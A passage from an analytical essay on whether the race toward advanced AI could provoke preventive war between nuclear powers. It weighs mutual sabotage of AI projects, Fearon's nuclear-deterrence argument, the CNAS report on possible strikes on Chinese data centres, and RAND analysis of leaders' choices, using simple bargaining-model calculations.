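Sabotage can solve the problem in principle. In the previous section's example of a sudden shift, B's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.05. B can expect 4 from war and at most 2.35 from a peace in which A grows stronger. Suppose B can sabotage A's project each year, and each success delays the shift by a year. If sabotage costs nothing and never fails, and B keeps half the prize in the meantime, B gets 5, the same as it would have got from the permanent equal split that A could not promise.

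But the sabotage has to be very reliable. If it fails more than about 4% of the time, B does better to go to war at once. B also does better to go to war if the sabotage always works but costs it more than a tenth of the prize each year. A can make peace more secure by conceding more. If B received 60% of the prize while the sabotage continued, it could tolerate a failure rate of up to about 9%. These figures come from a very simple example, but they show why an unreliable form of sabotage might not replace war for long.

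The threat of sabotage is supposed to make sabotage unnecessary, because A would see that its project was hopeless and not start it. Debs and Monteiro's argument about arms programmes works the same way and has the same weakness, since B can deter only projects it can detect. Rehman and colleagues point out another problem, which is that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. If it stands to lose nothing else, it may as well try.

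Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that presses on loses more than the project. It has to spend heavily on defending its data centres, which leaves less for research. It also reveals its intentions by ignoring warnings and refusing inspections, which helps its rivals justify harsher steps. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat of sabotage would be useful even if it didn't stop the project, because it could push developers away from the most dangerous methods. Their reply answers the objection only by relying on punishment beyond the loss of the project, which brings back much of the risk of war that sabotage was meant to avoid.

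The system also depends on two promises that no one can enforce. A has to leave its data centres vulnerable, although it would gain by protecting them. B has to stop at sabotage and not use the delay to overtake A, or A will become the declining state. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race in its simplest form, as a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In that model, the two countries end up sabotaging each other rather than holding back under mutual threat, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated.

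Still, B can more safely rely on a promise to remain vulnerable than on a promise to be merciful after victory. If A starts moving its computers into bunkers, B may see the construction while it can still respond, whereas B would discover a broken promise of mercy only when it could no longer do anything. MAIM therefore moves the commitment problem to an earlier point, where a broken promise is less disastrous, but does not solve it. This helps only if B notices the breach in time. A secret project would fully restore the original problem, so Delaney thinks the stability of the arrangement depends on verification.

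Hendrycks and Khoja go beyond the theory when they write that, without cooperative measures, escalation between rational states is "unavoidable". In Powell's model, war becomes unavoidable only when the shift in power is large enough compared with the damage war would do. For AI, both quantities are open to dispute. The claim is better supported if it is limited to states that expect total defeat and believe they can prevent it with bearable losses.

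### Where to draw the line

No event as unmistakable as a nuclear strike marks the point at which an AI project begins to threaten another country's survival. Delaney notes that the United States could add computing power a little at a time, so that China never faced a step large enough to justify an attack. Fearon's work on territorial concessions suggests this tactic could succeed, because a state will keep giving way if each concession is small enough. But Krainin's result about long declines means that China might attack early if it foresaw the combined effect of these steps.

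Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion. They think disruption would clearly be justified if a huge number of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation without human help. David Abecassis, another critic, has objected that such a process might take only days or weeks, too little time for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that if it proved faster, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier line with a wider margin of safety.

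The more awkward difficulty is that people and machines can share research in any proportion. The human share could shrink for years without disappearing on any particular day, and an outside observer would have trouble telling a laboratory that was 90% automated from one that was fully automated. Delaney calls this line "fuzzy" for the same reason.

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws that require people to behave "reasonably" work without defining the word. Delaney similarly points out that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and that this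 uncertainty probably makes Russia more careful. But Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and say that a threat to act when a rival reaches "AGI" would be useless.

The examples are more persuasive about what a threatened state will do than about what the threatening state will know. When a power grid fails or a jet crosses a border, both sides can see what the country being deterred has done, even if that country may not know exactly where the line is. With AI, the state making the threat may be unsure whether anything has happened. In the earlier example of a secret arms programme, the declining state attacked once it thought the chance of such a programme was above about one in three. A vague line combined with poor intelligence could also lead a state to attack on suspicion, possibly hitting a laboratory that had stayed within the limits.

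Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility could lead states to escalate too early or by mistake. They say this danger comes from building superintelligence and would exist even without MAIM, and that MAIM would reduce it through talks and inspections. If all other communication failed, the first small acts of sabotage would signal to the rival that it had gone too far. That may work if the rival notices the sabotage, identifies who was responsible and reads it as a warning, but covert sabotage is designed to prevent at least some of this. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack. That is true if the aim is only to stop a project, but it is hard to respond to a warning without knowing who sent it.

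### The argument in Washington

The idea has since moved into mainstream policy debate. On 27 August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. The report assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at human level on a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists, and examines what that would mean for the United States and China. Its nine recommendations include an exercise to work out in what circumstances and how Washington might intervene to stop China from building AGI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

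Press coverage presented the report as a call for military strikes. Collins (2026) ran under the headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* and attributed those words to a former Obama official. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public database, also described the report as suggesting strikes. But the report's recommendations don't mention strikes, and they include diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress toward AGI.

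Stokes did discuss military strikes, though. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, the report calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. Stokes wants the government to study bombing as one of several options, which falls well short of recommending it.

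He went into more detail at an online event in early September, the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒 reported in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026). He said the Defense Department and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to decide whether extreme measures were necessary. He discussed options from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and physical strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, and acknowledged that these could draw the two countries into full-scale war.

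The report gives only qualified support to the view that expected dominance justifies attack. It says that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail to. It also warns that AGI may arrive gradually and unobserved, in which case an American president might be asked to approve an attack without knowing whether AGI had already arrived. An exercise would be a reasonable way to test for this problem in advance, but it could also convince Chinese observers that the United States was preparing to strike, and so make China's own preparations look more urgent.

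In March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) described this as the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. The strikes weaken Delaney's point that physical attacks on data centres lie outside normal practice, but only slightly, because Iran was retaliating in an ongoing war against buildings that provided ordinary cloud services and was not trying to stop anyone from developing a new technology.

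Critics of Stokes focused on the danger of war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said it would be extremely reckless to risk a war between two nuclear powers over what a data centre might one day be used for. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and against targets in the United States. He said he hoped to prevent a war by making its consequences clear. 愛傳媒 noted that the two governments were then preparing their first formal talks on AI safety.

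Hu is a commentator, and his threats don't commit Beijing to anything. Delaney expects fear of escalation to restrain China, and Hu invokes the same fear as a reason for Washington to show restraint. Hu also urged China to keep building up its nuclear arsenal, which he called its final trump card in any military confrontation with the United States.

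## The view that nuclear weapons keep the shift too small to fight over

James Fearon, whose 1995 article laid the foundations of the modern theory of preventive war, doubts that the theory gives nuclear powers a reason to fight over AI. He makes his case in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a state that can destroy some of an attacker's cities stays dangerous to invade, however far behind it is in AI. Preventive war makes sense only if the declining state's prospects are about to collapse, and Fearon thinks nuclear weapons prevent that collapse. He applies this argument to everything from today's AI models to superintelligence.

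### How a nuclear arsenal changes the sums

In the earlier example of a sudden shift, B attacks because fighting today is worth 4 to it and peace at most 2.35. That example assumes a later war would cost A only 1. Suppose instead that B's nuclear forces would raise that cost to 5, half of everything at stake, and that AI lowers B's chance of winning to zero. A can then expect 10 − 5 = 5 from a later war, so B can bargain for up to 5 from next period on. Peace is worth as much as 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 to B today, so B has no need to attack, even though it would certainly lose a later war.

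Peace is possible here as long as A's expected loss from a later war is at least about 3.3. The expected loss is the damage from retaliation multiplied by the chance of retaliation. If A counts the destruction of its main cities as a loss of 50, a 7% chance is enough to protect B. If A counts it as a loss of only 10, because A thinks victory would decide the whole future, the chance must be about 33%. Nuclear weapons therefore give B less protection when A expects more from winning.

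Patell and Guest similarly say that, to have a decisive strategic advantage, the leading state would have to bring the harm it expects from retaliation below "unacceptably disastrous levels." They cite forthcoming work by Coates, who concludes that the technical conditions for this are so demanding that powerful AI alone would probably not be enough.

### An auction in place of a wrestling match

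Fearon compares past conflicts between great powers to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful side would usually win, and conflicts between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation or by using a few nuclear weapons, so a side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. How much each side cares about the dispute then matters at least as much as the strength of its army.

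His example is North Korea, which has 2% of China's population and less than half of South Korea's, with a far smaller economy than either. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a powerful ally. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but that doesn't make it safe to overthrow Kim Jong Un, who probably cares more about staying in power than anyone else cares about removing him. American superiority hasn't persuaded him to give up his weapons programme either.

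North Korea is an imperfect example, because its government survived for more than fifty years before its first nuclear test in 2006. China fought to save it in the Korean War, and Fearon himself notes that Seoul is dangerously exposed to conventional missiles from the North. Russia may be a better example. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out on the podcast 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's. Yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on matters that Moscow cares about enough to risk a nuclear war.

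An auction can also end in nuclear war, and Fearon expects that risk to grow with the intensity of the dispute. He lists Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan as places where the risk has been or could be serious. He claims only that AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another without suffering unacceptable losses.

### A first strike that disarms the rival

AI could overturn this in two ways. It could let a state destroy or disable all its rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike, or give the state a near-perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

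To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile missile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time. Fearon stresses that this involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse together. If a strike depended on 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work only 37% of the time. Planners could add backups, and some failures would be harmless. But they would have to estimate the overall odds from simulations they could never check against a real strike. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could produce a reliable estimate.

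*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that if a first strike succeeds with probability π and failure brings damage D, striking is worthwhile only when the prize is worth more than (1 − π)D/π, plus an amount for the fixed cost of acting. Apart from that cost, the prize must be worth more than the damage when success and failure are equally likely, but only about a nineteenth of the damage when success is 95% likely. A leader who trusted an estimate of 95% could therefore be tempted to strike, so Fearon's doubts about such estimates are central to his case. The paper takes a more alarming view of the AI race because it assumes that the loser would have no credible second strike.

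A 95% chance of destroying an entire nuclear arsenal is different from certainty of destroying 95% of it. In the second case, the surviving 5% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do enormous harm to the United States, according to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview.

Submarines are the hardest targets for a first strike. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and sound travels through it in complicated ways. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, and a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. The American navy tracked Soviet submarines quite well at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because the submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could make such tracking possible again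 for a time. But tracking most submarines would not be enough for a first strike, and the other side would be trying to make its submarines harder to find.

The defender has many ways of doing this, such as building decoys and choosing routes by a random process that no intelligence, however great, could predict without access to the result. Fearon also passes on a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy anti-submarine forces couldn't follow.

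A cyberattack might disable the networks that carry launch orders, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States already keep parts of these systems off outside networks and could isolate them more strictly. He suggests protecting radio messages that have to leave an isolated system with both strong encryption and printed tables of random codes.

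### Why more data may not be enough

Fearon takes part of this argument from Edward Geist's *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023). Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks that better sensors and computers will not show commanders where all of an enemy's forces are. Lin (2025) explains Geist's two reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*.

One problem is that the attacker's data may be wrong. An enemy can plant false information, and a faulty sensor can produce a convincing signal. To decide which data to ignore, the attacker needs a theory of how the data might mislead. More data can't settle the question, because they may be unreliable too.

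The other reason, from computational complexity theory, is that telling missile launchers from decoys can take too much computation. Suppose an attacker has detected 40 objects, each of which could be either, and the evidence about each depends on what the others are. There are about a trillion possible combinations, and each new object doubles that number. More sensors can rule out some possibilities, but they also add information that the computer has to reconcile. In the hardest cases the work grows much faster than computing power, and an answer is useless if the launchers have moved before the computer finds it.

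Lin admires the book but points out that this result applies to the worst possible case. Many real situations may be easier, and a computer can often find a nearly correct answer with far less work. This weakens the claim that computer science rules out a disarming strike. Still, a nearly correct answer is little help to an attacker that must find every submarine, and the defender will try to make the problem hard.

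Lin also notes that the defender knows its own forces better and can test countermeasures in private, while the attacker has to plan against ones it hasn't seen. Geist expects AI to be especially useful for this kind of deception. Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, praises Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines." If both sides have similar AI, it may do more to hide weapons than to find them, but this is less reassuring for a state that has fallen far behind.

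### A defence that stops everything

Aschenbrenner has predicted that superintelligence would give a military advantage that was "decisive even against nuclear deterrents." *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes passages in which he imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Fearon thinks a near-perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. The other side could add decoys, or use hypersonic missiles and orbiting weapons that change course unpredictably. It could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because it was worried about American missile defence. A state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones from commercial ships near its ports. Ukraine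 has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

These options make it hard to believe that any defence would be perfect, but some of them would make poor deterrents. A hidden bomb deters nobody until its owner reveals that it exists. The rival would then search for it, and might well treat finding a nuclear device in one of its cities as the start of a war.

### What a large lead in AI could buy

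*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the best technical case against Fearon. It argues that nuclear deterrence has survived because disarming a major power, though physically possible, would cost too much. A state with a large lead in AI could automate the design of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, and build them in numbers that are now unaffordable. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a submerged submarine, and lasers can find submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines.

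Decoys and extra missiles would help the other side only if it could afford them. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defence would lose a spending race. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the defence would win, because each new missile would cost ten times as much as the interceptor needed to stop it.

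That example requires a hundredfold fall in price. Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious on his figures. At two space-launch companies, research and development takes 28–48% of spending, and overheads such as finance and legal work take another 21–22%. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a tenth, the remaining costs, which include factory labour and materials, would also have to fall by about 70–80%. Pimpale does expect savings there. For example, a star tracker, a navigation device used on satellites, can sell for more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

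His argument is more convincing as a warning about how long countermeasures take. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. A rival whose research was speeding up could create several new threats in that time. Fearon says that a threatened state would respond, but that its speed and success would depend on political and organisational circumstances. His argument therefore holds only if the shift is slow enough or if countermeasures can be built faster than a submarine, as decoys and stricter network isolation might be.

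### Powers that no one can foresee

All these estimates are about technologies people can already imagine. Rendall and colleagues quote the political scientists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence would have the powers traditionally attributed to gods. Humans wondering whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

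Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. Each time the defender finds an answer, the other side gives superintelligence another power. Fearon says we can't usefully discuss policy if we assume superintelligence can do anything physics permits. The only rational response would then be to destroy all work on such AI everywhere, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. He thinks it's more productive to ask what a superintelligence could not do, such as travel faster than light or predict next week's lottery numbers.

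Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable. Before modern medicine nobody could conceive of a virus, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They make this point mainly about humans losing control of superintelligence, but it also applies to nuclear deterrence. Fearon says he has no considered view on the loss of control.

The reply casts more doubt on Fearon's confidence than on his reasoning. For most of the chapter he says that a disarming strike is "not likely," and he calls some of his judgements guesses, but in the conclusion he writes that "AGI will not lead to repeal of the nuclear revolution." The cautious version is easier to defend. He also makes an exception for highly effective mind control, which could be used on the people who guard or command the weapons. The limits on prediction and computation that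 he relies on elsewhere would offer little protection against that.

But a state can't tell how likely an unknown weapon is just from knowing that it's possible. B would prefer war only if it thought that the danger was large and close, and that attacking would remove it. If no one can foresee what superintelligence could do, B can't judge these things with much confidence.

### What leaders believe

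The defence analyst Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, thinks stability depends more on what leaders believe AI can do than on what it can do. Even if a disarming strike is impossible, a government that expects its rival to be capable of one soon may want to attack first. RAND (2020) likewise concluded from workshops with AI and nuclear experts that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on how adversaries perceive it as on what it can do.

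In the example, suppose B isn't sure whether its forces will remain a threat. A later war would cost A 5 if they do, but only 1 if A learns to disarm B. B would certainly lose that war in either case. Fighting today is still worth 4 to B, and B does better to attack if it thinks A has more than about a 42% chance of learning to disarm it. The threshold rises once B considers A's nuclear retaliation. B makes the same choice whether or not its fear is justified.

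This objection doesn't dispute Fearon's account of the technology, but it undermines the conclusion that nuclear powers have nothing to fight over. It also shows that uncertainty affects the two sides differently. A's leaders would need to be almost sure that a first strike would work before they launched one. Lalwani asked on 80,000 Hours whether an American president would simply trust an AI system's report that it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. But Chinese leaders might be afraid long before the Americans were sure, and the Chinese couldn't know how much risk a future president would accept.

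Intelligence gathering may not do much to reveal an AI breakthrough. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples after the first Soviet nuclear test, yet some officials in Washington still refused to believe that the Soviets had the bomb. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an AI breakthrough will probably produce no sign as clear as those samples.

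However, B can examine its own submarines and codes and run simulated attacks on them. Such tests could calm an exaggerated fear without any promise from A. If they reveal a real weakness, B can try to repair it, which is usually less dangerous than starting a war. Arguments like Fearon's could also help keep the peace if leaders on both sides found them convincing.

### Countermeasures that create new dangers

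AI might make retaliation less certain without coming close to preventing it. In the example, A's expected cost of a later war could fall from 5 to 4 without giving B a reason for preventive war. Fearon grants that such a change could still be dangerous, because states would build more weapons and change how they deploy and control them.

Pimpale expects governments to expand their arsenals and rely more on launching missiles at the first warning of an attack, perhaps before anyone has built a system capable of a disarming strike. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the less confident states are in their ability to retaliate, the more likely they will be to use AI in risky ways. If a government thinks an attack could cut its lines of command within minutes, it has more reason to give machines a role in the response.

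States were already expanding their forces for other reasons. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, Russia and China are upgrading their arsenals to fill what they see as gaps in deterrence. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

Fearon thinks a calculated first strike is unlikely even if leaders believe their chances have improved. He worries more about pre-emptive attacks in a crisis, which his argument about conquest doesn't rule out.

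Countermeasures could also create a new preventive motive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that a state with truly effective missile defence could launch a first strike without fearing retaliation. A leading military power that expected its rivals to build such a defence might attack before they finished it. Fearon's best answer is that the threatened state should make its retaliatory forces more secure in the safest ways it can. More submarines or better decoys, for example, would frighten a rival less than bombs hidden in the rival's cities.

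### Losing without being invaded

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so Fearon's argument largely doesn't cover them. He accepts that AI could help an attacker take territory from them, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But many of these countries would be too weak to fight a preventive war. In the earlier example of total defeat, a state needed a 29% chance of winning today for an attack to be worthwhile. A state with a lower chance would do better to rely on a nuclear-armed ally or try to build its own bomb, though a rival might then attack to stop it from building one.

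Nuclear weapons also protect some interests better than others. A threat to risk nuclear war is more believable when a government's survival is at stake than when the dispute is over a small island. Fearon therefore expects AI to matter in contests over marginal territory. It could, for instance, help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A large lead in AI could decide some disputes of this kind without threatening the existence of either nuclear power. Losing such a dispute would hurt the declining state, but probably not enough to justify a war with a nuclear-armed rival.

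The more serious objection is that a state with advanced AI might not need to invade anyone. It could grow so rich that other countries came to depend on its technology, and its rival's allies might gradually change sides. Fearon replies that a nuclear power can resist coercion on matters it considers vital by threatening to raise the risk of nuclear war. This works best against a clear demand, such as an order to surrender territory or replace a government, and less well when no single loss is large enough to make the threat believable.

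Political interference creates a similar problem. If AI could turn a population against its own government, the government might fall without an invasion. Fearon calls that degree of control over public opinion fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead. He may be right, but this prediction doesn't follow from his argument about nuclear weapons. A government that feared being brought down this way could threaten nuclear retaliation, but it would have to recognise the campaign as a foreign attack and persuade the attacker that it would risk its own cities to stop it.

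## The view that leaders would hold back from attacking

Fearon's argument fails if advanced AI can disarm a nuclear power, or if leaders come to believe that it can. Supporters of another argument for peace accept that the shift in power might be enormous, but still expect leaders to hold back. Attacking would risk a war now to prevent a danger that might never arrive, and the attack might not prevent it.

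Burdette and Demelash (2025) give the most systematic treatment of leaders' choices in their RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They consider how rapid progress toward AGI would affect relations between states, but do not make technical forecasts. After examining three scenarios, they conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

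### What a leader would have to weigh

In this framework, whether a leader attacks depends on what kind of power shift they expect, how well an attack would work, what their country would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway.

A large shift in power is more dangerous if it is also fast and lasting. Clark (2025), discussing the RAND research in *Import AI 430*, explains that a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces. The danger grows if AI can improve itself and change the military balance very quickly. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* suggests that the shift would be slower, because armies adapt to each other and AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victories rare in wars between great powers. Policymakers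 who accept this have less reason to attack early.

If a rival's whole AI project relies on a few large data centres, destroying them could set it back a long way. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend spreading computing over many protected sites, with enough spare capacity that no single site is essential. This should discourage an attack even if the potential attacker is just as afraid as before.

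An attacker would have to commit forces, but between the United States and China the main drawback is the risk of nuclear war. Attacks that are more likely to work also tend to be riskier for the attacker. A cyberattack might go unpunished but do little lasting damage, while missile strikes on every major data centre would do far more damage and be much harder for the victim to ignore.

Leaders also consider what a rival would do with its new strength. Burdette and Demelash include both a future war and excessive demands backed by the threat of one. Leaders' expectations about the rival help explain why a power shift alarms some states and not others. An American breakthrough in AI would leave Britain at least as weak as China relative to the United States, but Britain has no plans to bomb American data centres.

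They find that the risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and lasting gains for whoever builds it first. Clark points out that this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare but could also convince them that they must stop a rival from building it.

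### How sure a leader would have to be

The earlier examples assumed that B, the declining state, knew the shift was coming. Suppose instead that B thinks there is a probability q that its chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.05 next year, and that otherwise power will stay even. Fighting today is still worth 4 to B. If it chooses peace, it can get at most this year's whole prize, followed by a future worth 1.5 if the shift happens or 6 if it doesn't. In today's terms, that comes to

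1 + 0.9[1.5q + 6(1 − q)] = 6.4 − 4.05q

This is less than 4 only if q is above about 0.59. If B thinks the breakthrough is as likely as not, a peaceful deal is still possible.

But the deal may have to be generous, because the calculation assumes that A, the rising state, gives up everything it can. If A offers only an equal split for now, and keeps to it for as long as power stays even, B will attack once q exceeds about one in three, as in the earlier example of a secret arms programme. A still has to make concessions, though doubt gives it time to do so.

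B may also doubt that A would exploit its advantage. If B puts the chance of a breakthrough at 80%, and the chance that A would then use it against B at 70%, the chance of both is 56%, just under the threshold. Neither doubt is very strong, but together they are enough to make peace possible.

Uncertainty doesn't always restrain leaders. In this model only the expected fall matters, so a 59% chance of falling to 0.05 is as bad for B as a certain fall to about 0.23. Vague fears can therefore lead to war if the expected fall is large enough. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which summarises another RAND paper, suggests that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks.

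B's choice also depends on whether it can wait for better information. Suppose B will learn next year whether A's rise is real, and the odds in a war will still be even then. B can take half of this year's prize and, at worst, fight next year, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1 today. That is slightly better than fighting now, so B should wait even if A is almost certain to rise.

But the warning has to come in time. If q is 0.6 and A offers only equal splits, B should wait if it thinks it has at least about a 66% chance of learning the truth before it is too late to act. Good intelligence can thus prevent a war even when the news is bad. If AI progress becomes much faster or more secret, waiting is riskier.

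Burdette and Demelash also find that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the paper, repeats this finding. One possible reason is that a state with AGI has a lower threshold for attacking in the model. Suppose it would win a war today with probability 0.95, and thinks there is a probability q that its rival will catch up and make the odds even next year. Fighting is worth 8.5 to it and peace at most 10 − 3.6q, so it attacks if q is above about 42%, compared with 59% for the state that fears being left behind.

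The leading state would also have seen what AGI can do, while a state without it would have to guess. If the United States builds AGI first, the most likely attacker may therefore be the United States once China starts to catch up, rather than China before AGI is built.

### When a limited attack is worth the risk

These thresholds assume that war costs each side only 1. A full war between nuclear powers would cost far more, so a leader worried about a rival's AI would more likely consider a limited attack. A simple rule shows when this makes sense. Let s be the chance that the attack stops the rival's rise, q the chance that the rise would otherwise have happened, and L the loss that B would avoid. K is the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. The attack is worthwhile when

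s × q × L > K

In the running example, B can expect half of every future prize if power stays even, which is worth 4.5 in today's terms, counting from next year. If A rises, B's future is worth at most 1.35, so L is 3.15. Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that A will rise and a 50% chance that an attack would stop it. The expected benefit of attacking is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 3.15, or about 0.95.

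The operation itself might bring B a loss of only 0.1. But suppose it also carries a 2% risk of nuclear war, which B counts as a loss of 50. That risk adds an expected loss of 1, for a total of 1.1, and the attack isn't worth it. The risk would have to be below about 1.7% for B to gain from attacking, and it is hard to see how any adviser could estimate it that precisely.

The case for attacking is much weaker if the attack only delays A's rise. A year's delay postpones B's loss without preventing it, so L falls from 3.15 to about 0.32. The expected benefit is then about 0.09, less than the cost of the operation even if A never retaliates. A six-month delay provides about half as much benefit. B would have to delay A's rise by more than six years to gain half of what it would gain by stopping it permanently.

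A government that cares a great deal about the distant future has a strong motive to stop its rival permanently, but it gains relatively little from delaying it by a year. With a discount factor of 0.99, a year's delay is worth only 1% of a permanent stop, compared with 10% in the main example.

However, a short delay could be much more valuable if the two states are close. If A is only six months ahead, a six-month delay might let B catch up or reach the breakthrough first. L could then be almost as large as if B had stopped A for good. But A would then be falling behind and might attack in turn, so B would have to include that risk in K.

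### Whether sabotage could stop an AI project

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a response to the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that s would be high. A nuclear power can be almost certain that its retaliation would devastate an attacker, but a state that sabotages an AI project can't be nearly as sure of the result, because the developer may rebuild its data centres or move the work elsewhere.

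Developers now train their largest models on huge numbers of chips in a few places. Better methods of distributed training could let them divide the work among many smaller data centres, and an attacker would then have to disable more of them. Wildeford and Delaney add that a determined government could conceal some sites or put them underground. An attack on the known sites might then leave the most dangerous work untouched, and the attacker might not find out for some time.

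Destroying a data centre also doesn't destroy the model if the developer has a copy elsewhere. Developers store what a trained model has learned as a file of numbers, called its weights, which they can keep in several places. Running the model still takes a great deal of computing power, especially if thousands of copies are doing AI research, so an attack could slow the research without erasing the progress already made.

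A state that is behind could also steal the same files instead of attacking. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to, and so stay competitive even if its own developers couldn't keep up. A commenter on their article, defending the sabotage proposal, describes theft as arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft is certainly less destructive, and a leader who expects it to work has less reason to order a strike.

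Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are vulnerable now, whatever might be possible later. They think powerful states could block the supply chain for advanced hardware for months or years. A developer with the money to rebuild might then be unable to get the chips.

The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Wildeford and Delaney describe ways developers could make their projects more resilient, while Hendrycks and Khoja describe projects whose developers mostly haven't done so yet. The comment beneath the article accepts that the vulnerability might not last, and suggests that states might agree to keep their computing centralised even if AI came to need less centralised computing. That would preserve the threat of sabotage, but only if a state trusted its rival to keep the agreement.

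They also disagree about how much sabotage has to achieve. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states can agree on a more stable system that they can verify, but they don't expect it to prevent superintelligence forever. This is a serious answer to the problem of delay. If a year's delay had a 30% chance of leading to a permanent settlement, L would rise from 0.32 to about 1.17. In the worked example, that is still too low to justify a 2% risk of nuclear war, but it could justify a safer form of sabotage.

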